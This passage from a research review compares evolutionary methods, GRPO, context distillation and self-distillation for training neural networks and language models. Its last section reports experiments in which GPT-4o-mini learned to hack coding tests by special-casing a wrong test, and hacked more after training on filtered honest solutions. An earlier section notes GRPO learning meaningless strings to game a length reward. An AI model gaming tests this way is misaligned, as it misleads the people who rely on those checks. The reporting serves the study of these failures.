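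The other tests used a simulated cheetah. When it had to run at a target speed, Lamarckian evolution did best and Baldwinian evolution came second. When it had to run forwards and backwards in alternate episodes, Baldwinian evolution did best and Lamarckian evolution came last, because its cheetahs only learned to run backwards. Fernando and colleagues concluded that Lamarckian inheritance suits a narrow range of tasks, while Baldwinian inheritance suits a broad or quickly changing one.

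The evidence for this is thin. The direction task, running forwards or backwards, was compared over five runs, two of them Lamarckian. The two rules also differed in more than inheritance. Baldwinian cheetahs returned to their initial weights before every episode, while Lamarckian ones carried their learned weights into the next. Carrying weights over helped on the speed task because each target was only slightly faster than the last, but it hurt on the direction task because a cheetah that had just learned to run backwards then had to run forwards. The missing reset may explain the Lamarckian failure on direction better than inheritance does.

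The Baldwinian cheetahs also evolved to learn faster, with step sizes of 0.005 to 0.01, while the Lamarckian step sizes fell to 0.00001. No fixed behaviour could succeed in both directions, so selection favoured quick learning and an initial state that made learning easier, whereas in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation it favoured replacing learning with instinct.

Grimmer, in *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground*, derives a similar pressure from deaths in childhood. If a young animal survives trial n with probability sₙ, the logarithm of its chance of surviving them all is

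log F = Σ log sₙ

An animal must survive every trial, so learning a skill late can't make up for early danger. Suppose two animals each face ten trials in childhood, with a 50 per cent chance of surviving each trial until they learn a skill and a 99 per cent chance afterwards. The one that learns after a single trial has a 46 per cent chance of surviving childhood, while the one that learns after five has a 3 per cent chance. Grimmer shows that this sum is also the objective of MAML++, a variant of MAML that counts performance throughout learning.

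### Faster learning after 4,000 generations

In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, Midler and Pan Vazquez (2025) used a similar method on one task at a time. In the main experiment, a small network had to learn facts, for example that a canary can grow, move, fly and sing. In each generation, the program trained 100 networks for 100 epochs (passes through the data) and chose parents from the best three. It then made offspring by adding random noise to the weights the parents had before training.

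Over 4,000 generations, the networks' error stayed flat or rose. But when Midler and Pan Vazquez trained the evolved network for longer, it reached over 99 per cent accuracy in 148 epochs, compared with 1,597 for a network that had not evolved, even though no generation had passed on any learned weights. Evolving the network took far more training than this saved, since a constant population of 100 would have used 40 million epochs.

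Two reviewers for the journal eLife raised several objections. One asked how much of the improvement came from selection, and wanted a comparison without it. This matters because the noise alone could have changed the networks a great deal. Each generation added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every weight. Over 4,000 generations, this would typically move a weight by

0.01 × √4,000 ≈ 0.63

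even if the program chose parents at random. The original weights were all between −0.1 and 0.1. Networks with very small weights can be slow to start learning, so larger random weights might explain some of the gain. The other reviewer suspected that evolution had merely pushed the network's internal responses to different items apart, which would make the facts easier to learn. Random drift might do that too. A run with randomly chosen parents would help to settle the question.

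The reviewers also pointed out that the result probably depends on settings such as the 100 epochs of training per generation, and that natural evolution prepares animals for many tasks. One considered the method a rediscovery of earlier work, including that of Fernando and colleagues. Midler and Pan Vazquez had also grouped Hinton and Nowlan's simulation with models that pass on learned weights, but the simulation does not pass them on, as the reviewer noted.

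### Evolution strategies on language models

An evolution strategy keeps one set of weights and creates a temporary population around it by adding noise. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied this to every weight of language models with up to 8 billion weights. Each round has four steps:

1. The program makes 30 variants of the model by adding different random noise to the weights.
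2. Each variant reasons through the same set of questions and answers them.
3. The program gives each variant n a total score Rₙ, then converts it to Zₙ = (Rₙ − mean) / standard deviation.
4. It moves the original weights towards the noise of variants that scored above average, and away from the noise of those that scored below average.

The update is

new θ = old θ + α · (1/N) · Σ Zₙεₙ

where εₙ is the noise for variant n, N is the number of variants and α sets the size of the step. Each variant always writes its most probable next token, so any difference in score comes from its weights and not from chance in the writing. Earlier researchers had used populations of 10,000 or more for networks with only millions of weights, so it was surprising that 30 variants were enough.

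Qiu and colleagues do not mention Baldwin, but their method resembles the Baldwin effect if reasoning counts as learning. The score measures what a variant achieves after reasoning, while the update keeps only the noise added to its weights beforehand and discards the reasoning. The comparison is imperfect because the program blends all the variants into one set of weights instead of breeding from the best. Reasoning without any feedback may also be closer to using a skill than to learning one.

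An evolution strategy scores each model variant as a whole, so a single score can depend on more than one response. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses an evolution strategy for this reason. Its reward depends on how a model's direct answer relates to a separate response about its own knowledge, which is awkward for training that works on one example at a time.

### The same scores with GRPO

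GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the reinforcement learning method from the last section, also receives only a score for each response. To compare a model's responses to the same question, the program converts their rewards to advantages Aᵢ with the same formula as Zₙ. Leaving out a limit on how far each update can go, the weights then change in proportion to

(1/K) · Σᵢ Aᵢ · Σₜ ∇ log p(token t of response i)

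where K is the number of responses. This is the policy gradient from the last section, applied to every token. It makes the tokens of above-average responses more likely and those of below-average responses less likely.

Suppose the question is 15 per cent of 80, and there are two traces:

- Trace A: "10% is 8 and 5% is 4, so the answer is 12." This is correct and earns a reward of 1.
- Trace B: "80 minus 15 is 65." This is wrong and earns 0.

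The mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so both methods give trace A a value of +1 and trace B a value of −1.

With GRPO, the same model wrote both traces. Suppose it could have started a trace with "10", "80" or "First". The table shows how the two traces change the logits (raw scores) of these tokens.

| First token | Probability | Push from trace A | Push from trace B | Average |
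|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| 80 | 0.4 | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| First | 0.1 | −0.1 | +0.1 | 0 |

The model becomes more likely to start with "10". Similar calculations for the later tokens make it more likely to continue as trace A did.

With an evolution strategy, each trace comes from a different variant. Suppose the model has only three weights, and the noise was (0.8, −0.3, 1.1) for the variant that wrote trace A and (−0.4, 0.9, 0.5) for the one that wrote trace B. The update is

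α · ½ · [(0.8, −0.3, 1.1) − (−0.4, 0.9, 0.5)] = α · (0.6, −0.6, 0.3)

This calculation doesn't use the tokens in the traces, so the evolution strategy would have made the same update if trace A had been "I guess 12". GRPO, by contrast, would have made the model more likely to write "I guess".

An evolution strategy can still improve reasoning, because noise that makes a variant reason better will usually raise its score over many questions. With unlimited samples, both GRPO and an evolution strategy would follow the slope of the expected reward, although the evolution strategy would average that reward over nearby weights. GRPO extracts more from each attempt because it calculates how every weight affected the probability of every token, while an evolution strategy gets one number for each variant.

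### Which method learns better?

Qiu and colleagues mainly tested their method on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 with 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. The evolution strategy beat GRPO on all seven models they tried.

*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on four sets of problems with two small models. GRPO did better than the evolution strategy in seven of the eight cases. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) used a newer model and four different tasks, and the evolution strategy did slightly better on each. The table shows accuracy on Countdown.

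| Model | Study | Evolution strategy | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qiu and colleagues | 37.3% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Abdi and colleagues | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Qiu and colleagues | 16.8% | 13.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Abdi and colleagues | 15.2% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | Hoy and colleagues | 78.6% | 74.5% |

On the Llama model, the evolution strategy scored about the same in both studies, while GRPO's score almost tripled. Much of the original advantage therefore seems to have come from a weak GRPO baseline, even though Qiu and colleagues had searched for good GRPO settings for each model. A later paper by Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), *DART-ES*, also reports a small gap, with average GSM8K scores of 72.1 per cent for a standard evolution strategy and 73.3 per cent for GRPO. Their version of the strategy, which gives some problems more weight than others, scored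 73.5 per cent.

One of the original results is harder to attribute to a poor baseline. A Qwen model with 0.5 billion weights solved 0.1 per cent of Countdown puzzles before training. GRPO raised this to at most 0.5 per cent, and the evolution strategy raised it to 14.4 per cent. GRPO had almost no correct responses to reinforce, but the evolution strategy adds noise to the weights, which creates slightly different models, some of which may do better. This is the Baldwinian way out of the trap described earlier. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) also claims that evolution strategies cover reasoning problems more broadly than GRPO does.

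Qiu and colleagues also trained a model with a reward that depended only on how close each answer's length was to that of the shortest correct answer. With little or no penalty for departing from the original model, GRPO sometimes learned to write short strings of meaningless symbols. The evolution strategy never did so in their runs, even without a penalty. They suggest that GRPO has many chances to find such a trick because it chooses each token at random, whereas an evolution strategy benefits from a trick only if it still earns reward after small changes to the weights. This is a hypothesis based on one task, and the update rule does not prevent an evolution strategy from reinforcing a trick that many variants share.

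### Forgetting and random drift

Abdi and colleagues found that evolution strategies damaged abilities the model already had. While they trained a model on Countdown with an evolution strategy, they also tested it on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Its Countdown score levelled off after about 200 rounds, but its HellaSwag score kept falling and ended about 10 per cent below its best. With GRPO, the HellaSwag score stayed stable. The evolution strategy also moved the weights about 1,000 times as far as GRPO did, and changed nearly all of them, while GRPO left about 95 per cent almost untouched.

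Hoy and colleagues found a more mixed pattern when they trained a model on four tasks in turn. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5 to 73.8 per cent with the evolution strategy and rose to 78.3 with GRPO. But its score on a test of following instructions rose by 2.2 points with the evolution strategy and fell by 1.3 with GRPO.

They explain the large movement of the weights as a random walk. Most changes to a model's weights have no effect on the task, so nothing in the scores corrects the noise in those directions, and it builds up. If none of the noise affected the score, the expected squared distance from the starting weights after T rounds would be

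α²Td/N

where d is the number of weights. With α = 0.00075, T = 100, N = 30 and about 4 billion weights, the distance is about 86.6. The measured distance after the first task was 87.3. After all four tasks, the formula gives 173.2, and the measured distance was 173.0.

So almost all of the movement was noise. The model still learned because the small useful part of each step points in a consistent direction and adds up, while most of the noise doesn't affect performance on the task. But enough noise can disturb the model's other abilities.

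Developers may find it harder to foresee the side effects of training with an evolution strategy than with GRPO. They can read the text that GRPO reinforces, although the same update may also change the model in other ways. An evolution strategy reinforces random changes to the weights, and developers have no text to read that would show what else those changes will do. Hoy and colleagues measured how much training on one task changed the model's responses on other tasks, relative to the change on the trained task. Over three runs, this ratio was higher on average and varied more for the evolution strategy (mean 0.53, standard deviation 0.41) than for GRPO (mean 0.23, standard deviation 0.11). On the length task used by Qiu and colleagues, however, the evolution strategy changed the model's responses less than GRPO did, so the size of the problem depends on the task or the model.

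By the same formula, four times as many variants would halve the drift. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) presents a method called EGGROLL that makes large populations easier to run by building the noise for each weight matrix from two much thinner matrices. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculate that even the thinnest possible matrices add only about 0.1 per cent to the sampling variance when the weight matrix is 4,096 weights wide.

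## Training a model to do without its prompt or its written reasoning

In context distillation, developers run a model with a prompt that changes its behaviour, then train it to behave the same way without the prompt. This training uses the content of the model's output and no score, whereas an evolution strategy uses only the score of the model's reasoning and discards the content.

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, used this method to make a text predictor behave like an assistant. They wrote a prompt of about 4,600 words, containing 14 invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. Models with this prompt in their context behaved much like that assistant. But the prompt took up computing time and part of a limited context on every use.

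### Matching the prompted model

Context distillation reduces the loss

L(θ) = KL(p₀(· | C, x) ‖ p_θ(· | x))

where C is the prompt, x is some other text, p₀ is the original model, which stays fixed, and p_θ is the model in training. For the next token, KL is the sum over all possible tokens of

p₀ · log(p₀ / p_θ)

It is zero only when both models give every token the same probability.

Suppose a user asks for help, and the reply can start with only two tokens, "Sure" or "Why".

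| | "Sure" | "Why" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model with the prompt (the target) | 0.9 | 0.1 | |
| Model without the prompt, before training | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.15 |
| Model without the prompt, after one step | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

The first loss is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.8) = 1.354 − 0.208 = 1.146. As with AlphaGo Zero's moves, the loss's slope for each logit is the current probability minus the target, which is −0.7 for "Sure" and +0.7 for "Why". One step of size 1 on the logits makes the two tokens about equally likely, and further steps bring their probabilities closer to 0.9 and 0.1.

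Training a model on the text of a prompt has a different effect from distillation, as Askell and colleagues illustrate with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with this list in its context gives a high probability to 64 as the next number. Models they trained on the list became very confident at counting but never learned to start at 64. These models learned to produce the list, whereas distillation trains a model to produce what it would write after reading the list.

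### Inheritance without selection

Context distillation resembles the inheritance of an acquired trait more closely than AlphaZero or STaR does. The prompt changes the model's behaviour during an episode without changing its weights. Training then writes that behaviour into the weights, so later episodes start with it. Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, point out that the teacher (the model with the prompt) and the student (the model without it) begin with identical weights, so only the difference in context drives the training.

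Context distillation trains the student on whatever the teacher does, without selecting for good behaviour. STaR, by contrast, keeps only the traces that reach the right answer, and Waddington bred only from flies that responded to heat.

The comparison with Lamarck is an interpretation, and it has limits. The original model could already act as an assistant when prompted to, so training changed its default behaviour more than its abilities. Askell and colleagues also took all their targets from their largest model, which had 52 billion weights, and trained models of every size to match them. So only the largest model inherited its own behaviour, while the smaller ones learned from another model, which is closer to teaching.

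Distillation preserved most of the prompt's effect. It reduced the toxicity of the models' text about as much as the prompt did. When people compared the prompted and distilled models in conversation, they preferred the prompted one about 53 per cent of the time. Distillation also beat training on the prompt's text in a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, although the advantage was much smaller when both models received a short prompt. Askell and colleagues suggested distilling repeatedly, which they compared to giving a model a long-term memory.

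### How much passes into the weights

Snell and colleagues extended the method to worked examples and written reasoning. The table shows how well their models did with the extra material in context, and how well they did without it, both before and after training.

| Material in the context | With it | Without it, before training | Without it, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task instructions (overlap with model answers) | 43.4 | 9.0 | 34.7 |
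| Four examples of database queries | 27.7% | 0.3% | 22.1% |
| Eight examples of database queries | 28.2% | 0.3% | 27.9% |
| Written working for eight-digit addition | 93% | 0% | 95% |

Distillation kept about three-quarters of the benefit of the instructions and nearly all the benefit of eight examples. Ordinary training on the same database examples reached only 13.4 per cent with four and 18.9 per cent with eight. Distillation may have done better partly because it gave the model practice on many more questions, using answers from the prompted model.

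On ten tasks, Snell and colleagues gave a model prompts that explained why certain answers were right or wrong. The more an explanation helped when it was in the prompt, the more the model gained from distilling it (the correlation was 0.75). A developer can therefore get a rough forecast of what training on an explanation will do by first trying it in the prompt.

But the model may connect the new behaviour to the wrong cue. In another experiment, Snell and colleagues gave each of four classification tasks a number and trained a model to do the right task when it saw the number. They then shuffled the numbers and trained it again. The instructions were clear in both versions of the experiment, but in one, each task always came with its own kind of text, so the model learned to recognise the text instead of the number. It scored 68 per cent with the right number and 61 per cent with a wrong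 one. In the other version, every kind of text appeared with every task, so the model had to use the number to identify the task. It scored 70 per cent with the right number and only 16 per cent with a wrong one.

### Teaching with demonstrations

A fixed prompt gives the same guidance for every question. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, instead give the teacher an expert's answer to each question. Their method is called Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT). It resembles DAIL, described earlier, but has no second copy of the model to discourage shortcuts. Each training step has three parts:

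1. The student sees only the question and writes a response.
2. The teacher sees the question and the demonstration. At each point in the student's response, it gives a probability for every possible next token.
3. A gradient step moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's, so the teacher can improve as the student does. *Continually Post-training Small Models via Synthetic Self-distillation* (2026) describes a version in which the teacher's weights are frozen.

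Shenfeld and colleagues' loss reverses the order of the two models:

L(θ) = KL(p_θ(· | x) ‖ p(· | x, c))

where c is the demonstration. With the probabilities for "Sure" and "Why" above, this loss would be 1.36 instead of 1.15, because it weights each token by the student's probability and not the teacher's. Although their theory favours the reversed order, Shenfeld and colleagues found that the original order worked better in practice.

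They also show that reducing the reversed loss is equivalent to reinforcement learning with a reward for each token of

log p(token | x, c) − log p(token | x)

If a token has a probability of 0.6 with the demonstration and 0.2 without it, its reward is log 3, or about 1.1. A token that the demonstration makes less likely has a negative reward. GRPO gives a whole response one score, but here the demonstration provides a separate score for every token. Together these scores pass on much of the demonstration's content, which blurs the difference between using content and using a score.

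### New skills, new facts and forgetting

The method depends on how well the model can use a demonstration. On a test of choosing the right software tool for a request, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 42 per cent of problems without a demonstration and all of them with one. Shenfeld and colleagues read 50 of the teacher's reasoning traces and found valid reasoning in each, so the teacher did not seem to be just copying the answer.

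They compared SDFT with ordinary fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce the expert's answers directly, on chemistry questions, tool use and medical reasoning. SDFT scored higher on all three and caused no significant loss on six tests of general ability, while ordinary fine-tuning caused substantial forgetting. When they trained one model on the three tasks in turn, SDFT largely preserved the earlier skills, whereas with ordinary fine-tuning, performance on each task fell quickly once training moved to the next.

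One likely reason is that matching the teacher requires a smaller change to the model. The teacher's responses differed from the original model's by 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 for a model after ordinary fine-tuning. The source of the training text also matters. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained the student on responses written by the same teacher, it did better than with ordinary fine-tuning but worse than with SDFT. In SDFT the student trains on its own responses, so the training corrects mistakes it actually makes.

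The new facts came from Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, after the model's original training data ended. Some test questions were about the articles' contents, and others were about things that followed from them, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year.

| Method | Direct questions, every detail correct | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right article in the context, no training | 91% | 100% |
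| Training on the text of the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| SDFT | 89% | 98% |

On the skill tasks, the trained model did better than the original whether they had one attempt per problem or up to 128, so these gains don't look like the narrowing that Yue and colleagues found after reinforcement learning.

A model can inherit a behaviour only if it can first acquire it in its context, and smaller models are worse at acquiring behaviours this way. On the chemistry questions, SDFT scored lower than ordinary fine-tuning for a model with 3 billion weights, but four points higher at 7 billion and seven points higher at 14 billion. SDFT needed about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and took four times as long.

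The student sometimes inherited habits that Shenfeld and colleagues did not intend to pass on. The teacher's prompt included an article or demonstration, so its responses sometimes began with phrases such as "Based on the text". The student learned to write these phrases too, although it had no text to refer to. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss mostly solved the problem, but Shenfeld and colleagues call this a heuristic fix. It works because the phrases are easy to spot and appear at the start of a response, whereas a subtler habit could appear anywhere.

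### The case for leaving lessons in the context

Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Fast and Slow*, argue that a model should not store everything it learns in its weights. Developers can change a prompt easily and use a different one for each task. If training puts every task-specific trick into one set of weights, the model moves further from its original behaviour and may forget old skills or become worse at learning new ones.

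Fast-Slow Training alternates between changing the prompts and changing the weights. First, a second language model reads some of the main model's attempts, criticises them and proposes better prompts. The method keeps four or eight prompts that succeed on different problems. It then makes six reinforcement learning updates to the weights while the main model uses those prompts, and repeats the cycle.

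On program-output prediction, mathematics and fact-checking, this method needed between a third and about 70 per cent as many training steps to match the best score of reinforcement learning alone. Its scores also seemed to level off 2.9 to 7.7 percentage points higher. At equal scores, it had changed the model's behaviour by up to 70 per cent less, as measured by KL divergence.

The methods differed most clearly when Tiwari and colleagues trained the models on a second task, fact-checking. If a model had first learned mathematics through reinforcement learning, its fact-checking accuracy fell to about zero within 40 steps and stayed there. A model that had learned mathematics through Fast-Slow Training learned fact-checking almost as well as an untrained one. After physics training the gap was much smaller, 24.2 per cent against 19.9, so the collapse may depend on the first task.

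They also tried distilling the evolved prompts into the weights, but performance levelled off below that of their full method. This is the most direct evidence against context distillation, though they call it preliminary. The main comparison also uses written criticism to improve the prompts but only a score for reinforcement learning, so some of the advantage may come from the criticism rather than from where the lesson is stored.

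Prompts alone are not enough either. On the fact-checking task, accuracy was 10.6 per cent with the evolved prompts alone, 11.6 with the trained weights alone, and 21.2 with both. In mathematics, nearly all the improvement came from the weights. Shenfeld and colleagues also show that training on prompted behaviour need not cause much forgetting. But their model did slightly better on new facts with the article in its context than after any kind of training, so where the right text is always available, there may be little reason to distil it.

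### Removing the written reasoning

A reasoning trace, unlike a prompt, is text that the model writes for itself. Snell and colleagues used the same kind of training to remove it. They first used 500 examples to teach a small model, T5-small, to add numbers by writing out its working. The model then solved new sums this way, and they trained it to give the answers it had reached immediately, without the working.

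Distillation raised the model's accuracy on eight-digit sums without working from 0 to 95 per cent, slightly above the 93 per cent it had scored with working, and the distilled model used only an eighth as many tokens. With the same amount of data, training on the working first and on direct answers afterwards gave 72 per cent, and training on both together gave 61.

Addition is hard to do without written working when a carry runs through many digits. In 49,999,999 + 1, the first digit of the answer depends on a carry that starts at the last digit. A model that writes out its working can follow the carry one column at a time, but a model that doesn't has to work out the whole chain of carries before it writes the first digit.

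A general-purpose model of 11 billion weights did much less well on the same task. Its accuracy on direct eight-digit addition rose only from 1 to 17 per cent. Snell and colleagues had mixed 10,000 sums with more than 65,000 examples of other tasks to prevent forgetting, so the model may have had too little practice at addition. What it learned also helped with simple word problems, such as how many turkeys two people have between them, where its accuracy rose from 17 to 30 per cent.

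A more basic limit is that a network has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only so many steps in sequence before it produces a token. Each token of written reasoning gives it another pass through the layers and a place to record what it has worked out. If a problem needs more consecutive steps than the layers can perform, more training won't make the written reasoning unnecessary unless the model learns a method with fewer consecutive steps or has memorised enough to recognise the answer.

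Shenfeld and colleagues expected ordinary fine-tuning on short answers to suppress a model's written reasoning, and they expected SDFT to preserve it. To test this, they trained Olmo-3-7B-Think, a model that reasons at length, on medical questions paired with demonstrations that contained no reasoning.

| Model | Accuracy | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.2% | 4,612 |
| After ordinary fine-tuning | 23.5% | 3,273 |
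| After SDFT | 43.7% | 4,180 |

Ordinary fine-tuning made the model imitate the brief demonstrations, and its reasoning became shorter and its accuracy fell. SDFT kept most of the reasoning, because the teacher still reasoned at length after seeing a short answer. The experiment can't show that the shorter reasoning caused the lower accuracy, because fine-tuning also changed the content of the responses.

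Earlier results are consistent with this. Training on answers alone did worse than LeAct on unfamiliar poker cards and worse than STaR on CommonsenseQA. In both cases the model learned from supplied answers rather than answers its own reasoning had produced, so these results are a less direct test of removing written reasoning. The evidence so far suggests that, with enough practice, a model can learn to do a short, regular procedure such as addition without writing out the steps, but that it still benefits from written reasoning on varied problems. When a model does learn to work without written reasoning, developers can no longer read the steps to follow how it reached its answer.

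### When a network stops relying on its context

In context distillation, developers choose to move a behaviour into the weights. Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025), in *An Evolutionary Perspective on Modes of Learning in Transformers*, studied what happens when nobody makes that choice. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on two tasks that a network could solve either from its context or from its weights. They compare learning from context to an organism adjusting during its life, and changes in the weights to evolution.

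| | Sine waves | Handwritten characters |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How high is the wave at this point? | Is this character's label 0 or 1? |
| Help in the context | Ten other points on the wave | Two labelled characters, one of them the same as in the question |
| Reliability of the help | Less random noise in the points | A higher chance, ρ, that each label is correct |
| Stability of the environment | The wave changes less from one training step to the next | Each character is more likely to keep its label |

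The characters come from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 characters from many alphabets. A network can copy the label of the matching character in its context, or it can memorise the labels of all 1,623. For the waves, it can fit a new curve to the ten points or store one typical wave.

A correct answer doesn't reveal which of these a network has done. Ku and colleagues therefore gave the networks test questions in which the context contradicted the current training environment. They measured the error of each answer against what the context implied, E_context, and against what the training environment implied, E_weights. The network's reliance on context was

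S = E_weights / (E_context + E_weights)

Suppose the context implies a height of 0.8, and the current training wave has a height of −0.4 at that point. If the network answers 0.7, its squared errors relative to the context and the training wave are 0.01 and 1.21, and S is 0.99. If it answers −0.2, they are 1.00 and 0.04, and S is 0.04. An S close to 1 means the network relies almost entirely on its context, and an S close to 0 means it relies on its weights.

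After 50,000 training steps, models relied heavily on context when the environment changed quickly and the context was reliable. This reliance fell steeply in both tasks as the environment became almost constant. In the character task, most of the drop occurred near a stability of 1, where labels never change. Below 0.95, reliance on context depended mainly on whether the labels in the context were reliable.

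The sine-wave result needs some care. Ku and colleagues made each new wave by combining the last one with a random draw:

new settings = α × old settings + (1 − α) × random settings

The settings are the wave's height and horizontal position. Repeated averaging keeps them near the middle of their range. Over a long run, their spread is √((1 − α)/(1 + α)) times that of fresh random draws, which is one-third when α is 0.8. A more stable environment therefore also has less varied waves. Stability and reduced variety both make a single stored wave more useful, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

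### Shifts in opposite directions

Ku and colleagues also followed the networks during training. In the character task with labels that never changed, the networks relied on context at first and gradually shifted to relying on their weights. Ku and colleagues compare this shift to Waddington's genetic assimilation.

In the sine-wave task, the shift went the other way, so a prediction based only on the character task would have been wrong. With α at 0.8, the networks first relied on their weights and only later learned to use the context, especially when the points in it were accurate.

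Assimilation did not occur when the labels in the context were always correct. The networks continued to rely on those labels even if no character's label ever changed. Evolutionary theory would predict a shift to the weights here, because keeping the ability to adjust is usually a disadvantage to an organism. Ku and colleagues suggest that using the context may have almost no disadvantage for the network, or that memorising the labels may be too difficult to learn.

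The loss in the character task makes the first explanation plausible. If a label in the context is right 95 per cent of the time, a network that only copies it has an average loss of at least

−0.95 × log 0.95 − 0.05 × log 0.05 ≈ 0.20

and memorising the true labels could reduce this to zero. If the label is always right, copying alone can bring the loss to zero. Training then has nothing left to correct, and almost no pressure to memorise anything. Selection against Hinton and Nowlan's question marks only weakened, but here the pressure can disappear altogether.

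Context distillation avoids this problem by withholding the prompt from the student, so the student cannot rely on it. A penalty for using the context therefore matters mainly when the context stays available during training. For example, an ordinary reward for correct answers does not push a model to stop using a reliable prompt. Adding a penalty for length might, if the model can learn to do without the prompt.

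### The cost of learning each solution

To explain which solution appeared first, Ku and colleagues measured how hard each one was to learn. They added up a network's loss over the whole of training:

cost = −Σ log P(correct answer at step t, given training up to step t − 1)

A solution that the network learns quickly has a low total loss, because its loss is high for only a short time. The total for learning from context was measured in a constantly changing environment with perfect cues, and the total for learning in the weights was measured in a fixed environment with useless cues.

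In both tasks, the networks first adopted the solution that was easier to learn. For the characters, this was learning from context, because copying a label only requires matching two images, while memorising means learning 1,623 separate facts. For the waves, it was learning in the weights, because storing a typical wave is easier than developing a small statistical procedure to fit a new curve to ten points.

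Ku and colleagues tested this account by making memorisation easier. They reduced the number of characters from 1,623 to 100 in a nearly stable environment where the labels in the context were right 95 per cent of the time. The number of questions needed to see each of N characters several times grows roughly with N log N, so the full set takes about 26 times as many questions as the reduced one. With 100 characters, the networks started by relying on their weights (S was below 0.2), whereas with the full set they had started by relying on context.

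The networks with 100 characters later switched to context, even though the environment barely changed from one step to the next. The stability setting was 0.999, so each label had a 1 in 2,000 chance of changing at each step. Over 50,000 steps, a typical label would change 25 times, too often for memorised answers to stay correct.

The cost account therefore predicts which strategy a network will start with, while the stability of the environment and the reliability of the context largely determine which one it ends up using. Both predictions come from four-layer networks and tasks far simpler than language. Ku and colleagues compare only what the networks and biological systems achieve, and do not claim that the underlying mechanisms match.

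They also do not claim to have found a Baldwin effect. They leave it to future work to ask whether early learning from context helps a network find solutions in its weights that it would otherwise find slowly or not at all. Their experiments show learning in the weights replacing learning from context, but do not test whether the earlier learning made the later learning easier.

Tiwari and colleagues report a result that bears on this question, although they don't mention Baldwin in describing it. They trained a model to find paths through a network of points, a task it almost never solved at first. With reinforcement learning alone, it made almost no progress for about 250 steps. When the prompts evolved too, the model began to succeed after about 50 steps, which gave reinforcement learning a few successes to reinforce. The prompts helped training to begin, much as learning helped selection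 in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation. But the model still had the prompts in its context while its score rose, so the result does not show how much of the skill had moved into the weights.

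## Dispositions that pass through filtered or unrelated data

Context distillation copies whatever the prompted model writes, so it can also copy unwanted habits. A developer might try to prevent this by deleting every example of those habits before training. Several experiments since 2025 have found that this is often not enough, and that a model can pick up a disposition from text that never visibly shows it.

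### Training only on honest answers

Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, coding problems that came with test cases, one of which was wrong. A correct program fails the wrong test. To pass it, the model has to hack, which here means writing code that treats that test's input as a special case. The experiment had four steps:

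1. The model wrote solutions under a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message) that told it to pass the tests even if this required special cases. Under this prompt it hacked 28 per cent of the time.
2. The researchers sampled ten solutions to each problem, selected ones without hacks, and removed any remaining hacks with the help of a second model and their own reading. This left 146 examples.
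3. They trained GPT-4o-mini on these examples without the prompt that had encouraged hacking.
4. They tested it on new problems of the same kind.

The model hacked significantly more often after training, even though it had trained only on honest solutions. A control copy, trained on the same kind of solutions but with the prompt left in place, hacked less often than before.

Azarbal and colleagues kept only the attempts that didn't show hacking, yet hacking became more common. Selection alone should have made it rarer, as it did with broken veins in the line of flies that Waddington bred against them. Something in the text of those 146 examples must have made the model more likely to hack.

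### The role of the reasoning traces

Azarbal and colleagues think the cause was mainly the reasoning. Half of the traces in the training set mentioned the tests, 32 per cent included an intention to pass them, and 20 per cent noted that a test was wrong. In one problem, a test wrongly gave 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. The model considered adding a condition to pass the test, but then wrote a correct program. The filter kept the example because the program did not exploit the test, much as STaR's filter kept faulty reasoning that led to a right answer. Training then made the whole trace more likely, including the part where the model considered adding the condition.

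This would explain why the same data can raise hacking in one model and lower it in another. Suppose, for example, that a model hacks only after writing that it intends to pass the tests, and that training brings the share of traces with that intention to 32 per cent, matching the training data, but lowers the chance that the model then hacks from 50 to 20 per cent.

| | Traces with the intention | Hacks when it is present | Hacks overall |
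|---|---|---|---|
| Model that rarely hacks, before training | 5% | 50% | 2.5% |
| Model that often hacks, before training | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| Either model, after training | 32% | 20% | 6.4% |

When Azarbal and colleagues trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's solutions, hacking rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked often to begin with. But in every model, training without the prompt led to more hacking than training with it.

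Azarbal and colleagues also report that training on honest solutions without the prompt produced nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on only hacks. One commenter pointed out that this comparison is weaker than it seems because the ordinary training kept the prompt that asked for hacks, so the model could learn to hack on request rather than by default. In another comment, a reader noted that the filter makes training differ from testing, even though the problems are of the same kind.

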